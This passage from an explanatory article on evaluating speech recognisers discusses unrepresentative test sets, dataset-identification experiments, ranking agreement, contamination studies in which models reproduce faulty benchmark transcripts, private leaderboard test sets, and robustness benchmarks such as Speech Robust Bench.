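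Error rates can vary widely even within call-centre speech. The third system had an error rate of 13.7% on calls about one kind of insurance and 21.0% on travel bookings. The researchers suggest that bookings are harder because they contain more dates, places, prices and names.

### Newly collected speech

More recent studies also find high error rates on newly collected conversation, but some of the comparisons with public test sets are rough. *CASPER* (2025) introduces a collection of spontaneous English conversations and reports a 31% error rate for Whisper Large v3 on a 1.95-hour sample. The same model averages 7.44% on the leaderboard's short recordings. The two figures come from separate papers, and the transcribers may have followed different rules. The gap also doesn't prove that the public test sets lack such difficult speech, because the leaderboard averages audiobooks and speeches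 with meetings, on which Whisper makes many errors.

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It tests 40 recognisers on four new sets of accented, emotional, noisy and conversational speech, and scores them with the leaderboard's own scripts, so at least the scoring rules are the same. But it covers these kinds of speech because they are known to cause errors. The results can show how well recognisers handle such conditions, but not how often the conditions occur in use.

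*Vimarsha* (2026), a 100-hour benchmark for 22 Indian languages, goes further in this direction. The paper argues that existing Indian benchmarks give optimistic results because their audio is too easy. Its benchmark combines field recordings with hard segments selected from other audio. This may make it useful for comparing strong recognisers. But a sample of hard speech is no more representative than a sample of easy speech, so its average results are likely to be too pessimistic.

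Companies can test on recordings closer to their customers' speech. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) supplements public test sets with internal ones covering areas such as specialist terms, long recordings and live transcription. This is good practice for a developer, but outsiders can't check how the company chose the recordings.

Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) come much closer to a proper sampling plan in *Voice of India*. They recorded unscripted telephone conversations in 15 Indian languages and grouped the country's districts into 139 clusters by geography and dialect. Each cluster's share of the data follows its population in the 2011 census. The dataset contains 536 hours of speech from 36,691 people, and scoring accepts legitimate spelling variants. The average error rate of four recognisers that support all 15 languages ranges from about 4% in one district to 44%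 in another. A test set recorded only in large cities would probably miss much of this range.

The sample still differs from everyday speech. The speakers came from the community around one online platform and talked about assigned topics, and the researchers removed segments with poor sound. Among the remaining segments, ElevenLabs' recogniser had an error rate of 25.2% in the quarter with the worst sound and 15.3% in the quarter with the best, so including the removed segments would probably have raised the error rates.

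Within each population quota, the researchers also favoured segments with unusual words, which probably made the test harder because rare words tend to be harder to recognise. A word that occurs at most 100 times gets a weight of 50, a word that occurs more than 1,000 times gets 0.5, and a segment's score is the mean weight of its words. A segment of four common words therefore scores 0.5, while one with three common words and one rare word scores (3 × 0.5 + 50) / 4 ≈ 12.9. Removing bad audio and favouring rare words affect the error rate in opposite directions, and it is impossible to tell which effect is larger without knowing each segment's probability of selection.

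The census proportions also don't hold across languages. The set contains 46.9 hours of Hindi and 51.7 hours of Telugu, although Hindi has far more speakers, so a national error rate would need further weights. The census also counts residents regardless of how much they use speech recognition, so someone who dictates all day counts the same as someone who never uses it. *Voice of India* is good evidence about regional differences in phone speech, but a company that wants to transcribe court hearings in Kerala would still have to record some hearings for testing.

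Bhogale and colleagues report that models with low error rates on the read sentences of FLEURS often do substantially worse on their benchmark. They suggest that developers have overfitted to FLEURS. That may be true, but unscripted phone conversation is harder to recognize than read speech, so error rates would probably rise even without overfitting.

### Telling datasets apart

Image researchers have a more direct test of whether datasets are samples of the same thing. In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to tell which of 12 well-known datasets a picture came from. If all 12 had been random samples of the visual world, the classifier could only have guessed, with about 8% accuracy, but it did much better.

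Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with much larger image collections, gathered from the internet and meant to cover almost everything people photograph. A network identified which of three collections a new image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With six collections, it was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the three-way task, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

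Liu and He also split a single collection at random into three parts. The network could memorise which part each image belonged to if there weren't too many images, but it did no better than chance on new ones. So random samples of one population are indistinguishable, and the three original collections cannot all be random samples of the same population.

For two datasets of equal size, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

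½ + ½·D

where D, the total variation distance, is 0 if the datasets have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Any difference can raise D, even one that has nothing to do with what the pictures show. Liu and He tried to rule out such trivial clues by adding noise, blurring the images and changing their colours, and accuracy stayed above 75% in those tests.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, show that these checks missed an important clue to which dataset an image came from: the collections contain images of different original sizes, and shrinking them to a common size leaves traces. They isolated these traces by shrinking each image, enlarging it again and subtracting one version from the other. Networks trained only on the traces identified the dataset with 88% to 89% accuracy, better than networks trained on the images themselves. When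 Saleknia and Sabokrou instead grouped the images by content, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

The 47% from grouping probably understates the real difference in content, and 84.7% probably overstates it. Two datasets can show dogs and cars in different proportions without forming separate groups. A simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 66.9%, though some of the size traces may have survived in those features.

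A speech classifier would have even easier clues, since it could often separate Switchboard from LibriSpeech just by checking for sound above 4,000 Hz. High accuracy would confirm that the two are not interchangeable, but it wouldn't show that they cover speech badly, because phone calls and audiobooks should sound different and a good benchmark might well include both. Low accuracy wouldn't show good coverage either. A classifier couldn't distinguish two random halves of LibriSpeech, even though together they contain no phone calls.

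To learn about coverage, a researcher would have to train the classifier to distinguish the public test sets from a sample of speech in use. Recordings that it confidently classified as speech in use might show what the test sets lack, provided the researcher had removed clues such as the file format. But this method requires a good sample of speech in use.

### Datasets that claim diversity

Researchers often call a dataset diverse without checking. *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. The creators of only 52.9% explained why diverse data was needed. For 48.5%, the evidence of diversity included model performance, which is indirect at best because a model can do well by learning shortcuts. Of 21 datasets sampled from the real world, 13 lacked information on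 where and when the data was captured and who collected it.

The review did not include speech datasets, so its percentages may not apply to them, but its advice does. Zhao and colleagues ask dataset creators to define the kind of diversity they want, choose a measure that reflects it, and check that the measure works. They also warn that a larger dataset is not automatically more diverse. Hundreds of hours of earnings calls, for example, may include many accents but no children's speech or dinner conversation.

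A count such as "twelve datasets" is a poor measure of coverage if nobody has said which kinds of speech the datasets should cover. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) makes a similar point with the example of a dialect diversity measure that covers only a few of the major dialects, and so doesn't measure dialect diversity.

### Ranking systems without a representative sample

Defenders of public benchmarks can argue that many users only need to know which recogniser is best, not an accurate error rate. A benchmark can rank systems correctly even if its recordings are much easier than those in use. For example, if every system's error rate doubles on real calls, the order stays the same.

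*ASR in German* gives this reply some support. Although error rates vary widely between datasets, the same model is best on 12 of the 14 test sets and within 0.3 points of the best model on the other two. Someone who tested the six models on almost any one of these datasets would have picked a good model for the others.

The order is less stable among closely matched models. ContextNet's average is 12.5% and Citrinet's 12.8%, but Citrinet does better on five of the 14 sets, including speeches in the German parliament, where it leads by 1.2 points. Someone choosing between them by average to transcribe parliamentary debates would therefore pick the worse model. Because all 14 sets are public, they can show that rankings carry over between public sets but not to private speech.

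To test the reply, researchers would have to run the same systems on a public benchmark and on a sample of speech in use, and compare the two orders. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the study by Szymański and colleagues, the three systems have the same order on CallHome as in the call centre, so τ = 1. On Switchboard, one of the three pairs is in the opposite order, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33. Both values are weak evidence, because three systems in random order would match perfectly one time in six, and the reversed pair is only 0.2 points apart on Switchboard.

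A convincing test would need many more systems, including some close in quality, since almost any test set can separate a very good recogniser from a very bad one. Researchers would have to sample the speech in use by a known method and score it by the same rules as the benchmark. They should also fix the benchmark's datasets and weights before seeing the results, to avoid the overfitting that Likhomanenko and colleagues ran into. They would have to repeat the comparison for several uses, because a benchmark that ranks recognisers correctly for call centres may not do so for dictation.

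Even with a correct ranking, a hospital wouldn't know whether the best system is good enough. It would need to measure the error rate on its own recordings, though a few hours of carefully sampled speech might be enough.

The two rankings could also come to agree less as developers tune their systems to the benchmark. New datasets would not solve this, because developers can tune to them too. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) therefore calls new datasets "necessary but insufficient".

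## Whether models recognise the test set

Training a recogniser on the test recordings is the crudest way to tune it to a benchmark. Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, gives the example of a published Swiss German model. According to its documentation, the developer trained and evaluated it on a list of datasets that includes the All Swiss German Dialects Test Set.

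A model can also gain an advantage without having been trained on any of the test sentences. Another Swiss German system had a word error rate of 12.1% on a test set that shares no sentences with its training data. But 502 of its roughly 1,033 hours of training data came from the research group that made the test set, and the transcripts follow the same conventions. Some of the system's accuracy may come from having learned those conventions.

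A model tested on many datasets may still recognise each one. As *DeCRED* warned, it can learn each dataset's transcription conventions, and may then apply them whenever a recording sounds like that dataset.

### Faulty references, silenced numbers and two spellings

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume AI looked for this behaviour in 11 widely used open models. They chose passages where the recording does not support the exact wording of the reference transcript. A model that relies on the sound should seldom produce that wording.

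The first test uses errors in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, the European Parliament dataset. To find them, the researchers ran four recognisers over the test recordings and flagged a passage when all four contradicted the reference in the same way. This gave 1,113 errors in 745 clips, about 40% of all clips, and the errors affected roughly 3% of the reference words. They then counted how often each model reproduced the faulty reference instead of the correction.

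In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird describe a clip in which the speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President". The reference transcript leaves out "Thank you", and so did six of the 11 models. The researchers then had a speech synthesiser read the full sentence in other voices.

| Voice | Models that left out "Thank you" |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 6 of 11 |
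| Clone of the same speaker | 5 of 11 |
| Clone of a speaker from new parliamentary recordings | 1 of 11 |
| Generic synthetic voice | 0 of 11 |

The words were audible in every version, so the models that left them out of the original could evidently recognise them.

For the second test, the researchers silenced a number everywhere it occurred in a clip. They removed the year from a speech about the "2011 draft budget", and one model wrote "2011" anyway. On LibriSpeech, the models that did this most often supplied about 40% of the missing numbers.

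A model might simply guess a number from the words around it. The researchers therefore compared the probability that a model gives to the missing number when it hears the rest of the recording with the probability when the whole recording is silent:

audio lift = [ln p(number | recording) − ln p(number | silence)] / characters in the number

The model gets the same neighbouring transcript words in both cases, so a positive lift means something in the remaining sound made the number more likely. For Cohere Transcribe, the average lift was 1.52 on the original VoxPopuli recordings and 0.54 when a generic voice read the same sentences. At those values, a four-digit year would be about 440 times as likely with the original recording as with silence, but only nine times as likely with the generic voice. Whisper's lift was higher with the generic voice than with the original, so synthetic speech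 doesn't lower the lift for every model.

This test gives clear results for only a few models. Cohere's model recovered 18.5% of the numbers on VoxPopuli and 7.4% on new parliamentary recordings. Most other models recovered less than 8% on both, with little difference between the two.

The third test uses spellings that sound the same. LibriSpeech's transcripts have "any one" in some places and "anyone" in others, depending on the book. In a clip that ends "we should not shoot any one", six models used two words, as the reference does. In another, where the reference has "anyone", only two models wrote "any one". At least four models therefore changed their spelling between the clips. The researchers summarise this as a switch rate:

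switch rate = the smaller of (share of "any one" clips spelled "any one") and (share of "anyone" clips spelled "anyone")

A model that always uses one form has a switch rate of 0, and one that chooses at random has an expected rate of at most 50%. Eight of the 11 models exceeded 50%. Six also switched significantly more often than chance between "Mr", the form in VoxPopuli, and "Mister", the form in LibriSpeech. Old-fashioned wording could help a model guess that a book uses "any one", so the spelling test is weaker than the other two as evidence that models respond to the sound of a particular dataset.

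### Switching the behaviour on and off

The next table shows how often each model reproduced flagged reference errors. The second column gives results after the researchers appended eight seconds of ordinary conversation to each VoxPopuli clip. The last column gives results for parliamentary recordings from June 2026, which the researchers collected in the same way as VoxPopuli. All figures are percentages.

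| Model | VoxPopuli | VoxPopuli with conversation appended | New parliamentary recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23 | 5 | 15 |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21 | 20 | 12 |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21 | 3 | 17 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 5 | 19 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3 ASR 0.6B | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6 | 4 | 10 |
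| Voxtral Mini 3B | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Kimi Audio 7B | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The first six models also have the six lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, while the other five have rates of 6.5% or more.

Appending conversation to the unchanged parliamentary speech removed most of the behaviour in five of the top six models. Appending another VoxPopuli clip instead left it intact. The same five models also reproduced 4 to 10 percentage points more of the errors when cloned voices of new parliamentary speakers were followed by VoxPopuli audio than when they were followed by audio from elsewhere. Granite hardly responded to either change.

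Five of the top six models reproduced fewer errors on the new recordings than on VoxPopuli, but Phi-4 did not, and four of the bottom five reproduced more. The new recordings contain different errors, some of which may be easy for any model to reproduce by accident, such as a small word that a speaker swallows. The most informative result is therefore the gap between the two groups' averages, which shrank from 17 points on VoxPopuli to 4 points on the new recordings.

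The researchers also measured how a model's internal activations changed when a clip was followed by VoxPopuli audio instead of other speech. They then removed the component of the activations corresponding to that change while the model transcribed the 745 clips with flagged errors. In the models from Cohere and Nvidia (Canary and Parakeet), this replaced about nine in ten of the reproduced errors with what the speaker had said. Word error rates fell by 25% to 40% against the corrected references but rose against the original ones, which the benchmark uses for scoring.

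### What the habits are worth in a score

The "Thank you" clip shows how a model's habit of omitting courtesies can lower its error rate. The 16-word reference leaves out the speaker's "Thank you", so a model that transcribes everything makes two insertions, for an error rate of 12.5%. A model that also leaves out "Thank you" scores 0%.

Flagged errors affect about 3% of VoxPopuli's reference words, so a recogniser that made no mistakes would still have an error rate of about 3%. Cohere's model reproduces 30% of those errors, which lowers its error rate by about 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points. The same effect lowers Whisper's by less than 0.1 points. The difference of roughly 0.8 points on VoxPopuli becomes 0.1 points in an average over eight datasets. That is a small part of Cohere's two-point lead over Whisper on the Open ASR Leaderboard, but twice the gap between first and second place in March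 2026.

Low error rates and reproduced errors are linked partly because scoring software counts a reproduced error as a correct word. The two groups of models are at least 0.7 points apart on VoxPopuli, and reproduced errors explain only about 0.5 points of that gap on average. The top six may well be better transcribers too, but by less than the difference in their scores.

A model that omits courtesies only on audio resembling VoxPopuli will probably transcribe a customer's calls faithfully, but the points it gained by matching VoxPopuli's references won't carry over. Srivastav and colleagues, who maintain the leaderboard, hope to detect contamination by looking for models that do unusually well on one dataset compared with the others, but this would miss a model that had adapted to all eight. Testing on distorted copies of public recordings isn't fully reliable either, because some models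 kept reproducing the errors despite added noise and echo.

### Limits of the Hume study

The study covers two English datasets, and the test with faulty references uses only VoxPopuli. Its results don't show how much models have adapted to meetings or earnings calls.

The researchers also used a panel of four models to identify errors, and all four are among the five models that reproduced the fewest errors. A panel member would automatically score zero on errors it had flagged itself, so the researchers judged each member on errors flagged by the other three. Similar models may still agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, but human annotators had also marked 93% of the flagged errors in the part of the data they checked. When the researchers used the human corrections instead, Cohere's model reproduced 52% of the errors, the other five in the top group 38% to 42%, and the rest 7% to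 19%. Whisper, which was not on the panel, still had one of the lowest rates.

Nobody yet knows how the behaviour arises in training. In the Hugging Face version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the speakers in the test set also appear in the training set, but the top six models reproduced errors no more often for those speakers than for others. The models with high rates mostly trained on less than a million hours of audio, compared with 40 million for Qwen3, so benchmark data may have made up a larger share of their training data. That data need not have included test recordings, since VoxPopuli's training transcripts probably have the same patterns. Developers could also have picked the version of a model that scored best on the benchmarks. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

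Hume AI has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it publishes its own voice benchmark, RW-Voice-EQ Bench. Hugging Face's announcement of the benchmark, *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, mentions early signs that models reproduce known reference errors. But the researchers have released their scripts and the models' outputs, so others can check the counts. The Open ASR Leaderboard now has a "Benchmark fitting" tab that applies the tests of reference errors and spelling to all its models.

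### Test sentences in language-model training text

Recognisers with a large language model as their decoder, such as SLAM-ASR, may have been trained on the text of the test sentences. LibriSpeech consists of readings of books from Project Gutenberg, and many Common Voice sentences come from Wikipedia. Language-model developers train on both sources. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and found the source text of 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 development and test utterances (62%) and 10,388 of 32,796 for English Common Voice (32%).

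It is hard to measure the effect of such a leak in existing models. Language models trained on the Pile found the leaked LibriSpeech sentences slightly more predictable than the others, but so did a simple model that had seen neither group. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained their own language models in pairs. One of each pair had 82 additional books containing LibriSpeech test sentences mixed into its training text, and the other did not. They compared the models by perplexity:

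perplexity = exp(−(sum of the log-probabilities of the text) / number of words)

A lower perplexity means a model assigns the text a higher probability. In one pair, the leak lowered perplexity on sentences in the added books from 126.3 to 123.8. Training on the books twice lowered it by 4.7. Adding 82 books from LibriSpeech's training set instead lowered it by only 0.6, so the effect came mostly from the particular sentences rather than from training on more old books.

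The researchers then connected the largest language models, with 6.9 billion parameters, to a speech encoder. The table gives word error rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Test sentences | Without the leak | With the leak |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean, from the added books | 3.94 | 3.50 |
| LibriSpeech clean, other sentences | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| LibriSpeech other, from the added books | 6.85 | 6.97 |
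| LibriSpeech other, other sentences | 6.88 | 6.89 |

The leak gave the recogniser no consistent benefit. On the clean test set, the recogniser with the leak did better by 0.44 points on the added books, but also by 0.35 points on sentences that had not leaked. On the harder set, it did slightly worse on both. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the leak changes the probabilities too little to alter which transcript the recogniser ranks first.

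Leaked text therefore seems a smaller problem than learned habits, at least for models of this size. The largest language model showed the strongest effect on perplexity, and commercial models can be far larger and be trained on a popular book many times. Leaked text alone also can't explain why some recognisers in the Hume study supplied silenced numbers more often when the sentences were in the original voices than when other voices read the same sentences.

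*Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) cites earlier signs that GPT-4 had seen text from LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM. The study uses new recordings of unpublished text to avoid this problem in its experiments on West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands.

### Private test sets

The Open ASR Leaderboard added private test sets in May 2026. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two data suppliers, Appen and DataoceanAI, provided 11 sets of English recordings, with nearly 30 hours of speech in total. The title refers to "benchmaxxing", slang for raising a benchmark score without a matching improvement elsewhere.

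| Supplier | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Appen | 5.4 hours (Australian, Canadian, Indian and American accents) | 4.7 hours (Indian and American) |
| DataoceanAI | 4.9 hours (American and British) | 14.8 hours (American and British) |

Hugging Face runs each submitted model on the hidden recordings. It publishes an overall average that weights the two suppliers equally, and separate averages for read speech, conversation, American accents and other accents. It withholds the scores on individual sets so that developers can't target one supplier or accent.

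The private sets change the ranking. According to Appen (2026), IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B led on the public data with an average error rate of 5.33%. When the private data was included, Zoom Scribe v1 rose from fourth place to first, at 6.24%, and Granite fell to second. The size of Zoom's rise is uncertain, because Zoom is missing from Appen's own list of the public top five, and Zoom's March score of 5.47% would have put it third. On private data alone, the leaders were Qwen3 ASR 1.7B at 8.46%, AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro at 8.81% and Zoom at 9.12%. AssemblyAI's system was outside the top ten on public data in March.

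Appen says that these shifts reveal models whose public scores overstate how well they generalise. That may partly explain them, and it is suggestive that a smaller version of Qwen3 reproduced few reference errors in the Hume study. But the private sets also contain a different mix of speech, with far more casual conversation and several deliberately chosen accents. A model that had never adapted to any benchmark could fall in the rankings because it is weak on Indian English. To isolate the effect of adaptation, researchers need hidden recordings that match a public set as closely as possible, like the new parliamentary recordings in the Hume study.

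By default, the leaderboard still ranks models by public data only, because Hugging Face wanted to keep the private sets from affecting the main ranking. Users have to switch the private sets on. A developer who wants to top the main ranking therefore still has every reason to tune to public data. A reader pointed out below the announcement that both suppliers of the private sets also sell training data to companies that build recognisers. Hugging Face has asked the suppliers not to pass on the test recordings, but similar recordings from the same supplier could still help a customer's model. Using two suppliers reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

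Secrecy also makes a test set harder to check. Researchers found the errors in VoxPopuli because anyone can compare its recordings with its transcripts. If 3% of the words in a private reference were wrong, outsiders would have no way to notice. Commercial systems that run only on their developer's servers are another problem, because testing them presumably requires the maintainers to send the hidden recordings to the developer.

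Private recordings don't necessarily cover more kinds of speech than public ones. The 11 private sets add accents and conversation, but they contain only English and were not chosen to represent any particular use. Appen's *Benchmarked* reports that models had the most trouble with Indian and Canadian English and that conversation was much harder than read speech. The leaderboard's separate averages show each model's gap between read speech and conversation, but they combine Indian, Canadian, Australian and British speakers into one figure. They also don't show whether a model's errors on conversation come from hesitations, speed, vocabulary or the microphone.

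A hidden test set can still vary known factors. Treble Technologies, a company that simulates room acoustics, runs the *ASR leaderboard* with Hugging Face for speech recorded at a distance. It scores submitted models on a hidden test set. Speech Technology's *Treble Technologies and Hugging Face Benchmark ASR Models* lists echo, background noise, competing speech and room shape among the conditions the leaderboard covers.

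## Distorting clean recordings in known ways

A researcher can measure how much an echoing room harms a recogniser by adding a room's echo to a copy of a clean recording and running the recogniser on both versions. The speaker, the words, the microphone and the reference transcript stay the same, so any extra errors must come from the echo.

### Two copies of the same sentence

The WER degradation is the error rate on the distorted copies minus the rate on the clean ones. Comparing paired copies also cancels some quirks of scoring. For example, if the reference has "any one" and the recogniser outputs "anyone" for both copies, the subtraction removes those errors.

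To add noise n to a recording x at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, the researcher scales the noise by a factor g:

y = x + g·n, where g = ‖x‖ / (‖n‖ · 10^(SNR/20))

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 10 dB it has 10 times the power, and at 0 dB the two have equal power.

Echo requires a room impulse response, which is the sound that reaches a microphone after a single sharp click in the room. If h(0), h(1) and so on are its samples, the echoing speech is

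y(t) = h(0)·x(t) + h(1)·x(t − 1) + h(2)·x(t − 2) + …

Each moment of speech therefore arrives many times over, delayed and usually weakened, as it would after bouncing off walls.

Researchers can also increase a distortion in steps. *RIR-Mega-Speech* reports that error rates rose steadily with reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. A steady rise is stronger evidence that echo causes the errors than a single comparison would be.

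Hirsch and Pearce used this method in 2000 for Aurora, a test of spoken digits with added noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied it to photographs in ImageNet-C (2019), which includes many kinds of distortion at graded severities. According to Shah and colleagues, the early speech benchmarks used material too simple for modern recognisers, and most later ones covered only one or a few kinds of difficulty.

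### Speech Robust Bench

Shah and colleagues built Speech Robust Bench to cover many distortions in one benchmark. The version they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025 has 114 scenarios. They start from clean recordings of audiobooks and TED talks, and add environmental noise, music, other voices, echo and room responses. They also apply ordinary audio processing, such as filtering and resampling, and special effects, such as changes in speed and pitch. Most distortions have four severities, and the next table gives some of them.

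| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated room (reverberation time) | 0.27 s | 0.58 s | 0.99 s | 1.33 s |
| Echo (delay) | 125 ms | 250 ms | 500 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Faster speech | 1.25× | 1.5× | 1.75× | 2× |
| Higher pitch | ¼ octave | ½ octave | ¾ octave | 1 octave |

The benchmark also includes real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties, as well as synthetic voices. The real recordings have no clean copies, so the benchmark subtracts the error rate on LibriSpeech instead. For a dinner party, the difference therefore includes the effects of conversation, vocabulary and overlapping voices. Only the artificial distortions give the controlled comparison described above.

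### Dividing by the loss of quality

An average over many scenarios needs weights. Shah and colleagues follow ImageNet-C in dividing by a measure of difficulty, so that errors under a mild distortion count for more than errors under a harsh one. Their measure is the estimated loss of sound quality, which they get from two programs that predict how listeners would rate a recording. DNSMOS uses a neural network, while PESQ uses signal processing to compare the distorted copy with the clean one. The researchers reverse the ratings so that higher means worse, rescale them to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, and average the two programs. The published figures imply the formula

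normalised degradation = 100 × WER degradation / quality-loss score

For example, the recogniser Canary-1b has a WER degradation of 205 points on accented Spanish. The quality-loss score for those recordings is 29.3, so the normalised degradation is 100 × 205 / 29.3 ≈ 700.

DNSMOS and PESQ can give very different scores. For a mild treble boost, DNSMOS gives 20.8 and PESQ gives 2.1. For a mild slowdown, DNSMOS gives 18.9 and PESQ gives 85.9, perhaps because PESQ doesn't compare recordings of different lengths well. The published combined scores are 12.4 for the treble boost and 51.4 for the slowdown. The next table applies these scores to two invented recognisers.

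| | Recogniser P | Recogniser Q |
|---|---|---|
| Points added by treble boost | 1 | 3 |
| Points added by slowdown | 6 | 2 |
| Plain average | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Average after dividing by DNSMOS score | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Average after dividing by PESQ score | 27.3 | 72.6 |
| Average after dividing by combined score | 9.9 | 14.0 |

Q is more stable by the plain average and by DNSMOS, while P is more stable by PESQ and by the combined score.

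The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary. Undistorted speech has a score of 23.1, and the mild treble boost scores lower, as if it were less degraded. With the published scores, a point of error from the treble boost weighs 4.1 times as much as a point from the slowdown. If the researchers had rescaled the ratings to a mean of 100 instead of 50, the treble boost would score 62.4 and the slowdown 101.4, and the treble errors would weigh only 1.6 times as much. Comparing models within one kind of distortion, or by their plain WER degradation, is therefore safer than relying on small differences in the overall average.

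### Canary-1b and Whisper large-v2

The main result concerns two models that are now old, Nvidia's Canary-1b and Whisper large-v2. When Shah and colleagues wrote, Canary ranked first on the Open ASR Leaderboard and Whisper tenth. On Speech Robust Bench, Whisper ranked first and Canary fifth among the nine English models in the main results. The first row below shows word error rate, and the others show normalised degradation.

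| | Whisper large-v2 | Canary-1b |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech (WER, %) | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Accented speech | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| Audio processing | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| Environmental noise | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| White noise | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Special effects | 2.8 | 15.0 |
| Social gatherings, distant microphone | 40.9 | 45.7 |
| Social gatherings, close microphone | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Room acoustics | 4.5 | 15.3 |
| Synthetic speech | 4.4 | 5.7 |
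| Average of the nine kinds of degradation | 13.0 | 17.5 |

Canary makes fewer errors on clean speech than Whisper, but its normalised degradation is more than five times Whisper's on special effects and more than three times on room acoustics. In a plot of the separate distortions, Canary is much more sensitive than two Whisper models to echo, measured room responses, and changes in speed and pitch. A developer could use this result to improve the model, for example by training it on copies of the training recordings with added echo.

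Shah and colleagues suggest that Whisper's training audio included music, film soundtracks and speech from many kinds of rooms, which public datasets may lack, but they did not test this explanation. The quantity of audio can't be the whole reason, because Whisper base was trained on the same 680,000 hours and its normalised degradation on special effects was 22.5, worse than Canary's. Across all the models, larger ones tended to be more stable, while the amount of training data seemed to matter little.

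Canary's fifth place also depends on which models the researchers included. An earlier version of the paper has no results for Nvidia's Parakeet models, two of which finished ahead of Canary in 2025. Without those two, Canary would be third.

One category can also dominate the average. Canary's average on Spanish is 120.3, ten times Whisper's 11.9, mainly because of its value of 700 for accented speech. Without accents, the averages are 23.7 for Canary and 12.8 for Whisper, so Whisper is still more stable, but by a factor of less than two.

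### Less robustness or different weights

Whisper large-v2 would rank above Canary under almost any weighting of the categories, because it has lower degradation in eight of the nine and is only 0.2 behind in the ninth. Canary's rank relative to the other models depends more on the weighting. Without the special effects and room acoustics categories, it would overtake Whisper medium and finish fourth.

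The choice between added errors and total errors matters more. The paper's appendix gives results for distorted LibriSpeech before normalisation, although the heading labels them as normalised. Adding each model's clean error rate to these results gives its total error rate.

| LibriSpeech recordings | Canary: added | Whisper: added | Canary: total WER | Whisper: total WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
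| Undistorted | | | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Environmental noise | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| White noise | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Audio processing | 12.3 | 6.9 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Special effects | 12.7 | 1.6 | 14.4 | 5.5 |
| Room acoustics | 9.3 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 6.9 |

Environmental noise and accented speech both add more errors for Canary than for Whisper, but Canary still gets fewer words wrong in total. On accented speech, its total is 6.3% against Whisper's 7.6%. Based on these figures, someone dictating into a headset in a noisy office might prefer Canary, while someone recording in a bare hall would be better off with Whisper. The leaderboard and Speech Robust Bench measure different things, so their rankings can both be right.

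Part of Canary's advantage in total errors may come from scoring. Shah and colleagues remove punctuation and capitals, but they don't mention standardising numbers or contractions. They report error rates for Whisper of 3.9% on clean LibriSpeech and 12.1% on TED-LIUM. Radford and colleagues, who do standardise numbers and contractions, report 2.7% and 4.0%. If the 1.2-point gap on LibriSpeech comes only from differences in spelling, Whisper and Canary tie in environmental noise. The degradation figures are less affected, because most of these differences occur in both the clean and distorted copies and cancel out.

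### Conditions the benchmark leaves out

The paper's main text gives signal-to-noise ratios from 40 dB down to 10 dB for the environmental noise, but its appendix gives 30 dB down to 0 dB. If the main text is right, even the loudest noise, at 10 dB, is quite mild for recent recognisers. In *SQuTR* (2026), which tests spoken search queries, Whisper large-v3's English error rate was 4.10% at 20 dB and 4.48% at 10 dB. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* also found that noise at 10 dB had little effect on overall error rates.

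Real recordings can be much noisier. *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024) cites signal-to-noise ratios of about 2 to 7 dB for the real recordings in CHiME-3, a dataset recorded in noisy places. A test that stopped at 10 dB would miss that whole range.

Very loud noise can make words inaudible. To help distinguish errors caused by the model's weaknesses from errors on speech that nobody could transcribe, *Speech recognition in adverse conditions* (Katkov, Liotta and Vietti, 2026) also estimates how much of the speech remains audible at each noise level.

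The kind of noise matters too. White noise is easy to generate, but it resembles few real places. In *NOPE-HYPE* (2026), models trained with added white noise did worse than those trained with added recordings of real surroundings or a detailed simulation of them. That experiment concerned training, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that is stable under white noise will also be stable in a café.

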